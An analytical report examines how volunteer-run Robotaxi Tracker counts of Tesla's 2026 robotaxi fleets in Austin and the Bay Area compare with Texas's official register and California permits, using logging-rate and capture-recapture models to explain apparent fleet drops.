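Some cars moved from the supervised group to the unsupervised group when Tesla removed their monitors. But on the tracker, the unsupervised group gained only 14 cars between 30 April and late May, while the supervised group lost at least 26. At least a dozen cars that people had seen in April were therefore in neither group. This could have meant a longer wait for riders in Austin who didn't mind having a Tesla employee in the front seat.

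#### Early June

The confusion continued the following week. On 3 June Tesla announced that its unsupervised service covered the whole Austin metropolitan area, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) counted 20 unsupervised cars there on the tracker. The article compared this with the 27 that CleanTechnica had reported on 13 May and concluded that the number had fallen.

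A cumulative count shouldn't fall by seven unless administrators remove entries, so the figure of 20 was probably an active count. It may have been the total for all three cities, unchanged since 26 May. If it covered only Austin over seven days, the count there had risen from 14. Electrek's article of the same day doesn't resolve this, because it gives 20 active unsupervised cars in Austin in one paragraph and roughly 14 in the next.

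### Why were so few cars active?

Electrek noted that Tesla had not explained the low numbers. Outsiders and Tesla executives have pointed to safety checks and a coming rewrite of the driving software. Either could explain why the cumulative count stopped rising in mid-May, but neither explains why 19 of the 39 known cars went unseen for a week, unless Tesla was also taking cars off the road. Spare cars or a shortage of people logging rides would better explain the unseen cars.

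#### Safety checks

Musk said on the April results call that "rigorous validation" was limiting expansion, because Tesla did not want a single accident or injury as the service grew. Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said on the same call that before deciding to expand, the company examined every intervention by its test drivers and simulated what would have happened without it, according to Alvarez's transcript.

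Electrek went further and argued that Tesla seemed to be "pulling vehicles back" because more driving would mean more crashes. As support, it said unsupervised cars crashed at roughly four times the human rate. But Carscoops had first reported that rate, one incident every 55,000 miles, in January, and Tesla's first unsupervised customer rides were on 22 January. Nearly all of the miles behind it must therefore have been driven with an employee aboard. The rate might be a reason for Tesla to be careful, but it does not measure how the unsupervised cars performed in May. The comparison with human drivers is also imprecise, since EVXL put it at four to nine times the human rate, depending on the source and the baseline.

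Near the end of the April call, Musk gave a different account, saying that much of what held the cars back was "actually not safety issues but convenience issues", because software tuned for maximum caution sometimes kept a car from moving. Cars had got stuck at railway crossings, waited at lights that never changed, and circled the same block repeatedly because construction had closed a road on their route. He also described a line of perhaps a dozen Tesla robotaxis stuck in a left-turn lane in Austin behind a bus that a Waymo had hit. Musk gave no date and may have been exaggerating, but a dozen cars would be nearly as many as all the unsupervised cars people recorded in the city in the week to 26 May.

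Electrek called these convenience problems "safety constraints in disguise", which is partly right, since Tesla could make the cars less hesitant by accepting more risk. When Tesla reported its second-quarter results in the summer, Musk again called safety the "constraint", according to the columnist Liam Denning, quoted in DSHR's Blog's *More On Robotaxis* (2026).

These remarks make it plausible that Tesla was deliberately adding cars slowly, but there is much less evidence that it was withdrawing them. At the start of May, according to Basenor, Tesla moved the end of unsupervised driving in Austin from mid-afternoon to the evening. A month later it opened the whole metropolitan area to cars that, according to Electrek, had been confined to a small part of South Austin. A company withdrawing cars for fear of crashes would be unlikely to give the remaining ones longer hours and unfamiliar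 roads.

#### Waiting for v15

FSD v15 is the next major version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. In April, Musk described it as a complete overhaul of the software's architecture and hoped to have it by the end of 2026, or by early 2027 at the latest. He said it would make no sense to deploy unsupervised cars on a large scale while Tesla knew of major improvements that would make them safer.

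This is the best-documented reason for a small fleet, since it comes from the person who decides, but it does little to explain the difference between 20 cars and 40. Musk acknowledged that it depended on the meaning of large scale, and in the same answer said he expected Tesla to be in perhaps a dozen states or more later in the year. Elluswamy added that the Texas cars were running variants of version 14.3 and that Tesla would keep expanding on that version until v15 arrived.

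The tracker's figures fit that description for about two weeks after the late April call, with the cumulative count doubling from about 19 to 38 by 7 May. If the count stalled in mid-May because Tesla was waiting for v15, the company would have had to change its plans shortly after announcing them.

#### Cars in reserve

Any taxi fleet has cars that are charging or being cleaned or repaired, and a company running a small trial may keep more cars idle than it needs to. Tesla had cars that customers were not riding in. The tracker listed 56 inactive vehicles in Austin on 13 May, more than the 48 rider vehicles there. Two weeks later, Tesla's registered fleet in Texas was 42 vehicles, about twice the number of unsupervised cars that people had recorded in a week.

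The service also had long gaps. In April, Electrek repeated an earlier finding that the cars operated less than 30% of the time. The Dallas Express noted that the tracker's Houston page read "Service Unavailable" on the afternoon of 3 May, when six unsupervised cars were on record in the city.

One logged ride in seven days is enough to count a car as active, so short hours alone don't make it inactive. For a reserve to explain the whole gap, about half of the unsupervised cars would have to sit idle for a full week. The 30-day figures suggest that some sat idle for longer. About 19 of the 39 cars joined the unsupervised count on or after 29 April and would have qualified for the 30-day total automatically. Of the 20 older cars, that leaves about 14 that were seen again and six that nobody had recorded in a month. A month's absence is better evidence than a week's that a car is off the road,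 though Tesla could have retired those six, sent them for repair or put them to some other use.

A reader whose comment Electrek featured in June proposed that every car needed its own remote monitor, so the number of monitors limited the fleet. If so, a shortage of monitors would limit how many cars could be out at once. Tesla could still send out different cars on different days, and a weekly count would include them all.

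#### Too few people logging rides

Some working cars may have been missing from the tracker's count because it had few volunteers. AppGoblin, which combines App Store listings with its own estimates, put the tracker's iPhone app at about 131 monthly users in spring 2026. People could also report through the tracker's website, so there were probably somewhat more contributors than that, but not all of the app's users would have been in Texas or ridden in a Tesla.

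Records from the two newer cities were especially sparse. By 3 May, 16 days into the service, people had logged 29 rides in Dallas and 52 in Houston, or about 13 a week across the five cars in Dallas and 23 a week across the six in Houston. A few regular riders could account for most of those rides, and a car that never picked one of them up would look idle.

*Autonomous vehicle predictions 2026* reports 342 unsupervised rides statewide over 90 days, apparently in the early summer, and uses them to argue against a large hidden fleet. If 50 cars had been sharing those rides in Austin, each would have appeared about seven times, yet the tracker had only 28 plates there. This is strong evidence against dozens of cars that nobody had ever recorded. It doesn't rule out that people missed known cars in a particular week, because 342 rides in 90 days is only about 27 a week, fewer than one for each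 of the 39 cars on the tracker's list.

So the tracker could easily have missed working cars in late May because it received few reports. It is harder to say whether reporting had declined since April. Volunteers who enjoyed finding new cars had fewer left to find after 7 May, and some may have lost interest.

In August, McKanna found that the site had been missing unsupervised cars. It had shown 28 active cars across six markets in Texas and Florida, but after McKanna revised its sources it showed 54 in Austin alone, according to The Next Web. McKanna did not say when the figures had started to lag. If it was before the last week of May, the count of 20 was too low for reasons unrelated to Tesla.

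## What happened to the California cars?

Robotaxi Tracker's 30-day count of Tesla's supervised cars in the San Francisco Bay Area fell from 107 in late April 2026 to 52 in late May. The tracker's counts of 165 and 9 cars are not comparable. The 165 included every Tesla ride-hailing car in Texas and California in late April, 107 of them in the Bay Area. The 9 covered only the Bay Area in late May, over a much shorter time window.

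### Where the 165 and the 9 came from

Electrek published both April numbers on 30 April and said they covered cars "seen in the last 30 days". On 26 May it wrote that the Bay Area fleet had "cratered to just 9" from 107, and that the total had fallen from 165 to 34. A week later, Electrek (2026) omitted the Bay Area figures and reported only that the total, "including supervised Bay Area vehicles", had gone from 165 to 34. A reader who only partly remembers these articles could easily mistake 165 for the California figure.

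Electrek did not say what period its count of 9 Bay Area cars covered, but it was almost certainly seven days. The 9 cars are part of the seven-day total of 34, and Carscoops reported 52 Bay Area cars over the past 30 days, so the 9 cannot be a 30-day count.

The drop from 107 to 9 is 92%, while the drop from 107 to 52 is 51%. Across all locations, the 30-day total fell 44%, from 165 to 92. One of these 30-day windows ended around 30 April and the other in late May, so the comparison is roughly between April and May.

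Electrek also checked the longer, 30-day chart and wrote that it "still looks terrible", with a peak around December 2025 or January 2026 and a steady decline afterwards. That description is fair, since the fleet count had fallen by almost half in a month, but this is a much smaller drop than the one in the article's opening paragraphs.

### Earlier counts and the 158 "withdrawn" cars

The tracker's Bay Area count had risen quickly over the winter. CleanTechnica reported 106 cars on 1 December 2025, and Jalopnik reported 128 later that month. Electrek (2026) later put the year-end figure at around 130.

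In January, Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet reaches new milestone that should expel common complaint* reported a tracker total of 200 cars, 158 of them in the Bay Area. Blockchain.News' *Tesla Expands Autonomous Model Y Fleet to 214 Vehicles* (2026) cited a 22 January X post listing 164 Bay Area cars and said the combined total had grown 6.5% in five days, so the total of 200 dates from about 17 January. By 10 March the Bay Area count was 355, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Hits 400 Active Vehicles*.

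| Date | Type of count | Bay Area cars | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Probably cumulative | 106 | CleanTechnica |
| Late December 2025 | Probably cumulative | 128 | Jalopnik |
| About 17 January 2026 | Probably cumulative | 158 | Teslarati |
| 22 January 2026 | Probably cumulative | 164 | Blockchain.News |
| 10 March 2026 | Probably cumulative | 355 | Basenor |
| 30 April 2026 | 30-day active | 107 | Electrek |
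| 26 May 2026 | 7-day active | 9 | Electrek |
| Late May 2026 | 30-day active | 52 | Carscoops |

The 355 cars Basenor called "active" can't all have been active in the 30-day sense. The 30-day count peaked around the turn of the year, when the tracker knew of fewer than 170 Bay Area cars in total, so it never reached 170. A reader who overlooks the table's second column would think Tesla had lost 248 cars between March and April.

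The January figure reappeared in China on 5 June, when 刘 (2026) wrote in the *National Business Daily* article *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* that Tesla had withdrawn 158 Bay Area cars with safety staff aboard. The article gives no source for this. The number exactly matches the mid-January count, so the most likely explanation is that somebody compared that count with the 20 unsupervised cars of late May and assumed that all the California cars had gone, although volunteers had recorded 52 of them in the month before. 刘 also placed all 20 unsupervised cars in Austin, but the tracker listed six of them in Dallas and Houston.

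### Why every California car has a driver

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers for hire in the state, with or without a driver. Tesla applied to the CPUC for a transportation charter-party permit in November 2024 and received it in March 2025. Under this permit, Tesla owns the cars and its employees drive them, according to BusinessGhana's *What Tesla can and can't do in California*. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) notes that limousine firms hold the same kind of permit.

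The permit does not cover autonomous vehicles, even with a safety driver. Terrie Prosper, the CPUC's director of strategic communications, said in July 2025 that Tesla had no approval for autonomous passenger service, "paid or unpaid, with or without a driver", and had not applied for it. ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* quoted her shortly before the service opened.

Tesla can nevertheless use its driving software on these trips, because California does not count Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as autonomous. It is a Level 2 system, which means the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible for the car. Any driver in the state may use such a system, even while carrying paying passengers. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes the Bay Area service in these terms in a footnote and gives the charter permit number.

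Tesla's California permit does not explain why the count fell in the spring, because it had not changed since before the service began. Carscoops wrote in May that state regulators were still blocking Tesla from running unsupervised cars. Tesla does need their permission, but EVXL reported in March that the company had not asked for it.

### What the state's records can and cannot check

Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, must report on their driverless services to the CPUC, which publishes the data every quarter. According to Electrek, a CPUC official named Tsen confirmed in March 2026 that Tesla's cars "are not subject to the autonomous vehicle program reporting requirements". The quarterly data would have been the obvious check on the tracker, but it doesn't include Tesla.

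EVXL accused Tesla of fighting to block transparency requirements. In comments to the CPUC, Tesla said it did not oppose reasonable rules for Level 2 systems in hired cars, such as driver training and advance notice to customers, neither of which would have shown the public how many cars were running.

The CPUC holds a list of the vehicles and drivers that Tesla has recorded under its charter permit. Particle.news' *Tesla Starts Driverless Employee Rides in Austin* reported 1,655 vehicles and 798 drivers on the list, up from 28 cars in August 2025. The article seems to date from around December, when the tracker's count of Bay Area cars was between 106 and 128.

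The difference is more than tenfold, but it doesn't prove that volunteers were missing 1,500 working taxis. Tesla had listed about two cars for every driver, so at least half the cars had to be parked at any moment, and more whenever some drivers were off duty. The list does make Musk's January claim of "well over 500" cars easier to believe.

It may also help explain the pattern in the tracker's numbers. Volunteers had found 355 Bay Area cars by 10 March, but they recorded only 107 in the 30 days to late April, at most 30% of the cars they knew about. If Tesla drew its taxis from a pool of more than a thousand, volunteers would keep seeing new plates and seldom see the same one twice. The cumulative count would climb quickly while the active count stayed low, even if Tesla retired no cars. This is a guess, since nobody outside Tesla knows how it assigned cars to drivers.

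The list is about five months too old to show whether Tesla removed cars in April or May.

### Why did the count fall?

Tesla did not explain the fall, and Electrek's safety argument is weak for California, where a human driver was already in every car.

#### Fewer cars on the road

A supervised fleet can shrink overnight if the company schedules fewer drivers. Tesla had been recruiting factory and sales staff to drive at roughly $25 to $30 an hour, according to Particle.news, and could presumably have sent them back to their old jobs. It had some reason to do so, since a Bay Area ride needs a paid driver and does little to show that the cars can operate without one. But Electrek, Carscoops and EVXL, which all reported the fall in late May, mentioned no driver layoffs and no riders who had found the service unavailable.

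Tesla's mileage puts a rough limit on how much supervised driving can have declined. Cumulative paid miles rose by about 700,000 in the second quarter, from about 1.7 million at the end of March to 2.4 million at the end of June, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026). Electrek calculated that the first quarter added the same amount. Quartr's *Tesla (TSLA) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) put all unsupervised driving up to late July at just over 380,000 miles.

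If all 380,000 of those unsupervised miles were paid miles driven in the second quarter, Tesla employees would have been aboard for the other 320,000. That would be about 54% fewer supervised miles than the 700,000 in the first quarter. The actual drop must have been smaller, because some of the unsupervised miles were driven in the first quarter and some in July.

The calculation is imperfect because it assumes that Tesla's total includes the Bay Area, relies on rounded figures, and combines the California cars with the supervised cars in Texas. Normal mileage in April could also mask very low mileage in June. Even so, the mileage fits a Bay Area service that shrank by half or less better than one that almost disappeared.

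In July, Electrek cited the flat mileage to argue that Tesla's expansion was an illusion, and repeated its claim that the fleet was smaller than in April. But if Tesla had lost four-fifths of its cars by late May, as the fall from 165 to 34 implies, the remaining cars would have had to drive far more each day to keep the quarter's mileage level.

#### Fewer people logging rides

Volunteers may have lost interest in tracking the California cars. By May, a ride with a Tesla employee at the wheel was no longer much of a novelty, and the people most likely to use a robotaxi tracker could watch the unsupervised service grow in Texas instead. The weekly count of unsupervised cars in Texas was slightly higher in late May than in late April, so any loss of volunteers would have to be mainly in the Bay Area.

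The Bay Area's low count in the final week of the month is consistent with sparse reporting. In Texas, volunteers recorded 20 of the month's 33 unsupervised cars that week, or 61%. In the Bay Area, they recorded 9 of 52, or 17%. If volunteers log each car only rarely, they will record far fewer cars in a week than in a month, even if the fleet doesn't change. A sudden cut in service during the last week would produce the same pattern, so the ratio alone is not enough to identify the cause.

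Later figures show that a low seven-day count can accompany a much higher 30-day count. On 22 September 2026 the tracker's seven-day count for Austin was 8 cars, while volunteers had seen 179 of Tesla's Texas-registered cars in the previous 30 days, as Lambert reported. The two counts also cover different areas, and the 8 includes only cars seen carrying passengers.

#### A change in the tracker

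The Next Web reported that McKanna changed how the site gathered or counted its data in August, and he may have done the same in May. If the seven-day total already excluded photographs taken from the kerb, the 9 could have been too low. But there is no record of such a change in May, and it would not easily explain why the 30-day figure also halved.

Robotaxi Tracker's automatic checks of Tesla's waiting times also covered the Bay Area and could have shown whether the cars had gone. If Tesla had cut the service to a handful of cars, waits should have lengthened sharply or the app should have shown no service across much of the area. Neither Electrek nor Carscoops quoted these data when they reported the drop.

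Tesla probably ran fewer Bay Area cars in May than in April, since the 30-day count halved and the mileage is consistent with a sizeable decline. It is unknown how much of the halving came from Tesla running fewer cars and how much from changes in the volunteers' tracking. The further drop from 52 to 9 comes from switching to a shorter window, so it is poor evidence of any change in the fleet.

### The service after May

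Sherwood News' *The number of Tesla Robotaxis on the road has been going down*, which seems to date from early June, also reported a big drop in the tracker's Bay Area count. But it described the fleet there as "substantially larger" than the one in Texas, where it put the number of active unsupervised cars at about 30, down from about 40. That ranking is consistent with the 30-day count of 52 Bay Area cars, but the seven-day count would reverse it.

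In July the Bay Area was still one of Tesla's seven live markets and the only one with a safety driver, according to *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026). The service was still running in November 2026, with a driver in every car.

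## How did the counts compare with Texas's official register?

On 28 May 2026 Tesla had 42 cars on Texas's register of automated vehicles. Robotaxi Tracker's cumulative count of unsupervised cars in the state was 39 that week, or 93% of the official total. Its seven-day active count was 20, or 48%. The register makes a large hidden fleet of unsupervised Teslas very unlikely, but it does not show how many of the 42 were picking up passengers.

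### Who had to register

The register comes from a 2025 state law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*. It requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) before using automated vehicles to carry passengers or goods commercially "without a human driver". Each day of unauthorised operation is a separate misdemeanour. The law took effect in September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the last of the detailed rules came into force, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

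Texas law counts a vehicle as automated if it can drive at Level 4 or Level 5. A Level 4 car drives itself under set conditions, such as within a mapped area, and doesn't need a person ready to take over. A Level 5 car could do so anywhere. Tesla itself classified its vehicles as meeting this definition, although The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) points out that it had previously classed them as Level 2. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) says private owners don't need authorisation for personal use.

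It is less clear whether a Tesla with a safety monitor needs authorisation. The law defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle "who controls all or part of the dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking and monitoring the road. A monitor in the passenger seat watches the road, but watching may not amount to control. If it does, Tesla could leave its supervised cars off the register.

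TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) records that the City of Austin asked about remote staff while the department was writing its rules. The department replied that a remote operator is not a human driver because the operator is not in the vehicle. Tesla therefore needs authorisation for a car with nobody in the front, even if an operator in Palo Alto is helping it.

Texas's autonomous vehicle law covers only the commercial transport of people or goods. Quartz (2026) described it more broadly, writing that companies must report their fleets if they "test or deploy" autonomous vehicles. When Austin asked whether a newcomer needed authorisation for testing and mapping, TxDMV said it depended on the facts.

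### What companies file and what the public can see

For each vehicle that it intends to operate, a company must give TxDMV the vehicle identification number (VIN), year, make and model. The rules don't ask for the licence plate. The company must also state that each vehicle:

- can obey Texas traffic law
- has a recording device
- has a driving system that complies with federal law
- can bring itself to a safe stop if that system fails
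- has a Texas title and registration
- has the required insurance.

The company also certifies that the Texas Department of Public Safety has the company's plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. Authorisation is free and does not expire. TxDMV must approve any application that meets the filing requirements, so the register depends on the companies' own statements. A car can be on the register before it has carried anyone, because companies list the cars they intend to operate.

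TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) explained in April that companies add and remove cars through an online account. They have 30 days to report a material change, and TxDMV can immediately suspend the authorisation of a company that fails to report one. Austin asked whether a material change meant every added vehicle or only major changes, and TxDMV wrote "the addition of another vehicle" into the rule. It did not include removals, so companies may be slower to delete cars they no longer use.

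The list can therefore be up to a month behind the fleet, and it can change in large steps. On one afternoon in November 2026, Tesla's list grew by 201 cars, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

On 2 June, TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a public page for checking a company's authorisation. The page shows the vehicles on a company's list, but not where they operate or whether they have carried passengers. Austin had asked TxDMV whether companies must report fleet sizes and local counts to cities, and the department said this was outside its authority. The tracker's figures for Austin, Dallas and Houston therefore have no official equivalent.

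### The first figures

The first published totals were 577 vehicles for Waymo, 317 for Avride, 47 for Nuro, 42 for Tesla and 35 for Zoox. Avride and Nuro are smaller developers of self-driving vehicles.

Some reporters treated these registered vehicles as working taxis. Insurance Journal described Tesla's 42 vehicles as "operating as robotaxis", and Dnistran wrote that Waymo had 577 taxis "offering rides". Either could be true, but the register isn't enough to confirm it. Some of the totals may also include test cars. In February, Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed one emergency plan for Zoox's robotaxis and another for its test fleet, which suggests Zoox may have registered both.

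Waymo had 577 cars registered in Texas, nearly 14 times Tesla's 42. EVXL described Tesla's fleet as 42 "with maybe 20 actually working" but made no similar adjustment for Waymo. Dividing 577 by 20 would make Waymo's fleet look 29 times as large, but some of Waymo's cars must have been charging or under repair too.

### How close was the tracker?

The table compares the tracker's late-May counts for Texas with Tesla's 42 registered cars. The figure of 40 is Carscoops' 30-day total minus the Bay Area cars.

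| Tesla cars on Robotaxi Tracker, Texas only | Date in 2026 | Cars | Compared with 42 registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised, cumulative | 29 May | 39 | 93% |
| Unsupervised, 30-day active | Late May | 33 | 79% |
| Unsupervised, 7-day active | 26 May | 20 | 48% |
| Supervised and unsupervised, 30-day active | Late May | 40 | 95% |

Tesla received its authorisation on 14 May, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a day after CleanTechnica reported the tracker's cumulative count of 39. If Tesla filed its list when it was authorised and didn't change it for two weeks, the 42 cars listed were those it planned to use in mid-May.

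#### The 39 cumulative cars

The 93% figure compares two totals, which may not count the same cars. The tracker's unsupervised list had 39 cars, so it was missing at least three of the 42 registered cars. It would be missing more if it still included cars that Tesla had retired. Nobody had recorded six of the 39 cars for a month. If Tesla had left those six off the register, the list included at most 33 registered cars and was missing at least nine.

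Volunteers are nonetheless unlikely to have missed most of the 42 registered cars. If they had missed more than half, they would have found at most 20, and at least 19 of the 39 cars on the tracker's list would be unregistered. Only six of the 39 had gone unseen for a month, so at least 13 of the unregistered cars would have been on the road within the previous 30 days. Tesla would have had to withdraw more than a third of its recently active unsupervised cars just before the rules took effect, or keep using them without listing them, and neither seems likely.

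The register also limits how many unsupervised cars the tracker could have missed. Tesla had to list every car it intended to use without a driver, and it risked its authorisation if it failed to report later additions. Tesla could have had a few more cars than the 42 if it had added them very recently, but hundreds more would have been a serious breach of the law.

#### The 20 active cars

At least 22 of the registered cars were not recorded running unsupervised in the week to 26 May. Some were probably parked, as EVXL suggested, but others may have carried passengers who didn't log their rides, or may have run with a monitor aboard. The counts therefore don't show that 48% of Tesla's registered fleet was working, or that volunteers recorded 48% of the working cars.

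#### Cars with monitors

The closest match in the table, 95%, includes about seven cars that seem to have had monitors. The count of 39 is the better comparison if Tesla registered only its unsupervised cars, and the count of 40 is better if it registered every car then giving rides in Texas. The totals are too similar to show which cars Tesla registered.

Tesla did not register every car it had ever used with a monitor. On 13 May the tracker listed 104 rider and inactive vehicles in Austin alone, so at least 62 of them were not on the register two weeks later. Tesla may have retired those cars, moved them elsewhere, or decided they did not need authorisation while an employee was aboard.

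### Did the 42 include Cybercabs?

Tesla's 42 registered cars almost certainly included no Cybercabs, the company's taxis without steering wheels. The first seven Cybercabs appeared on the register on 31 August 2026, and Tesla's earlier entries were all Model Ys, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab fleet grows in Austin ahead of launch event* (2026). On 31 May, 32cars.ru (2026) also described the registered cars as Model Ys and wrote that Tesla was still preparing the Cybercab for service.

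EVXL wrote that Tesla's Level 4 certification applied only to the Cybercab, which must be wrong if all 42 registered cars were Model Ys. The mistake may have come from a video Musk shared around the same time, which showed Cybercabs leaving the Texas factory with nobody aboard. Driverless cars need authorisation on Texas roads only if they are carrying passengers or goods commercially.

The tracker classed its Cybercabs as test vehicles, so they were not among the 39 unsupervised cars either.

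### Did anyone match the cars?

No one appears to have matched the tracker's cars to the registered ones in May. Companies registered cars by VIN, while Robotaxi Tracker asked volunteers only for plates. Volunteers could have linked the two records by also noting the VIN at the base of a car's windscreen.

A matched list would have shown which registered cars volunteers had missed, whether Tesla had dropped the six that nobody had seen for a month, and whether any car the tracker labelled as supervised was on the register. Somebody had evidently linked the two sets of records by September, because Lambert reported how many of Tesla's Texas-registered cars volunteers had seen in the previous 30 days.

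### Could Waymo provide a second check?

The tracker may have missed a much larger share of Waymos and supervised Teslas than of unsupervised Teslas, perhaps more than half. This can be checked for Waymo, which had 577 registered cars. If the tracker had found fewer than 289 Waymos in Texas by late May, it had missed more than half of them.

Nobody seems to have published the tracker's Waymo count for Texas in May or June, so the test is not possible. The site warned in April that its Waymo records were "incomplete" and that coverage varied significantly between areas. A large shortfall is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. The site's Waymo growth chart doesn't help because it doesn't use volunteers' sightings.

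Even a very low Waymo count would be weak evidence about the Tesla figures. Waymo had many more cars, and they operated in San Antonio as well as the three cities where Tesla offered rides. The tracker's volunteers also had less reason to look for Waymo's cars, since Waymo published its own fleet totals.

For supervised Teslas, the best official comparison comes from California. Dnistran put Tesla's Bay Area fleet at roughly 580 cars in late May, probably using the tracker's cumulative count. The state's list of Tesla's charter vehicles had already reached 1,655 by about December, according to Particle.news. If the 580 came from the tracker, volunteers had found only about 35% as many cars as Tesla had listed. This is consistent with volunteers missing more than half of the supervised cars, but Tesla may never have used many of the listed cars to carry passengers.

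## How many cars can a week of logged rides miss?

A week of logged rides can miss half the cars in a fleet that is working normally. If volunteers record each car once every ten days on average, a seven-day count of a 40-car fleet will come to about 20. The tracker showed 20 unsupervised Teslas in late May, when Texas's register listed 42.

### The chance of missing a car

An active count depends on the number of cars in service, the length of the window and the logging rate, which is how often, on average, the tracker's contributors record a given car. A rate of 0.1 a day means one record every ten days.

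Suppose the records come at random and at the same rate for every car. At a rate of 0.1, a car has about a 90.5% chance of going unrecorded on any one day. To go unrecorded all week it must do so seven days running, and 0.905 to the power of seven is about 0.5. In general, if the logging rate is r per day, the chance that somebody records the car at least once in T days is

1 − e^(−rT)

where e is about 2.718. Multiplying this by the number of cars in service gives the expected count. The table uses an invented fleet of 40 cars, all of them in service throughout.

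| Logging rate per car per day | Expected 7-day count | Expected 30-day count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 31 |

When the rate halves from 0.1 to 0.05, the weekly count falls from 20 to 12 and the 30-day count from 38 to 31, even though no cars have left the fleet. The 30-day count is therefore a steadier guide to fleet size, but it is slower to fall when cars do leave.

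The logging rate depends on how long Tesla runs its cars each day as well as on how many volunteers report rides. A car that runs four hours a day will carry fewer reporting riders than one that runs twelve, so shorter hours lower the count. With automatic ride logging, the rate would also depend on how many riders had installed Robotaxi Tracker's app.

Chance also affects the count. If there were 40 cars and each had an even chance of being recorded, the weekly count would usually fall between 14 and 26. The number of unsupervised cars recorded rose from about 17 in late April to 20 in late May, and both counts are well within that range.

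### Applying the model to Texas

Nobody has published a logging rate for May, but it can be estimated from the late-May counts of 20 unsupervised cars seen in a week and 33 in a month. If the fleet size and logging rate were constant, the rate was about 0.13 logged rides per car per day and the fleet had about 34 cars.

The investors' forum thread that counted 342 unsupervised rides in 90 days gives a second estimate. That is 3.8 rides a day, or just under 0.1 for each of the 39 cars on the tracker's cumulative list. At that rate, the model predicts a weekly count of about 19 if all 39 cars were in service, close to the tracker's count of 20. The agreement may be partly luck, since the rides seem to date from early summer and don't include cars that people photographed from the street.

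By August, volunteers were recording the cars more often. The Next Web reported 170 logged rides across 54 Austin cars in two weeks, or about 0.2 rides per car per day. At that rate, a week of logs would include roughly three-quarters of a fleet, though McKanna had changed the site's sources by then.

Chance is a poorer explanation for the six unsupervised cars that nobody recorded for a month. At a rate of 0.1 per day, a working car has a 5% chance of going unrecorded for 30 days. About 20 cars had been on the unsupervised list for that long, so under the model about one of them would go unrecorded by chance. Some of the six had probably left service or were doing very little work.

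### How much of the Bay Area drop came from the window?

Electrek reported a 30-day count of 107 Bay Area cars in late April and a count of 9 in late May that almost certainly covered seven days. If volunteers recorded each Bay Area car once every 10 days on average in April, they would have seen 95% of the fleet in 30 days, which would put the fleet at about 113 cars. A seven-day count at that time would have found about 57.

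For the count to fall to 9 with all 113 cars still in service, the logging rate would have had to drop roughly eightfold, to about 0.012. The shorter window can explain a drop from 107 to 57, but the further drop to 9 must have come from fewer cars, fewer records per car, or both.

The eightfold figure depends on the assumed rate of 0.1, which is a guess, but a lower limit holds for any steady rate. If volunteers never recorded the same car twice, a week would yield 7/30 as many cars as a month. Repeat sightings can only raise that fraction, because they make up a larger share of the month's records than of the week's. A seven-day count in late April should therefore have been at least 25 (107 × 7/30), even if Tesla used some cars far more than others. A fall from 25 to 9 still requires almost a threefold drop in the number of cars, the logging rate or the two combined.

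The model also strengthens the case that reporting in the Bay Area was very sparse by late May. If Tesla had only halved the fleet and volunteers had kept recording each car at a rate of 0.1, the 30-day count of 52 would have come with a weekly count of about 28. The actual weekly count was 9. Any steady rate should have produced a weekly count of at least 12, and chance could explain the difference between 12 and 9. The other possibility is that Tesla parked most of the cars shortly before the final week.

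If the logging rate was that low, far more than 52 cars were probably in use. At one record per car every 100 days, a 30-day count of 52 would imply about 200 cars. The rate is again invented, so this isn't an estimate of the Bay Area fleet, but California's list of Tesla's charter vehicles was long enough for a fleet of that size.

### Estimating the cars nobody saw

Capture-recapture is the standard way to estimate how many members of a population have not been seen. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then catch a second sample and count how many are marked. *Reducing effects of dispersal on the bias of 2-sample mark-recapture estimators* (McNair, Ruetz and colleagues, 2018) traces the method to fisheries work from 1904 or earlier.

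The Norwegian fisheries scientist Knut Dahl gave an example in which someone marks 100 trout in a small lake and later catches 150 fish, 50 of them marked. That catch included half of the marked fish, so it probably included half of all the fish, and the lake holds about 300.

A licence plate can serve as the mark in a capture-recapture estimate. In *Use of Capture-recapture Techniques to Estimate Public Use*, surveyors wrote down plates at random times to estimate how many vehicles were visiting a 12,547-hectare wildlife area.

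Dahl's simple ratio breaks down if the two samples have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. Most fisheries managers use a version that the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed in 1951:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here N is the total number of cars, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers people recorded in the first and second weeks, and m is the number they recorded in both.

Suppose volunteers record 17 cars one week and 20 the next, with 12 cars in both. The formula gives 18 × 21/13 − 1, or about 28 cars. The volunteers have seen 25 different cars, so they have probably missed about three.

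The 17 and 20 match the tracker's weekly totals for late April and late May, but those counts were four weeks apart and the overlap of 12 is invented. The two weekly totals alone aren't enough to work out the size of the fleet, because the estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 23 if the two weeks had 15 cars in common, and 41 if they had only 8.

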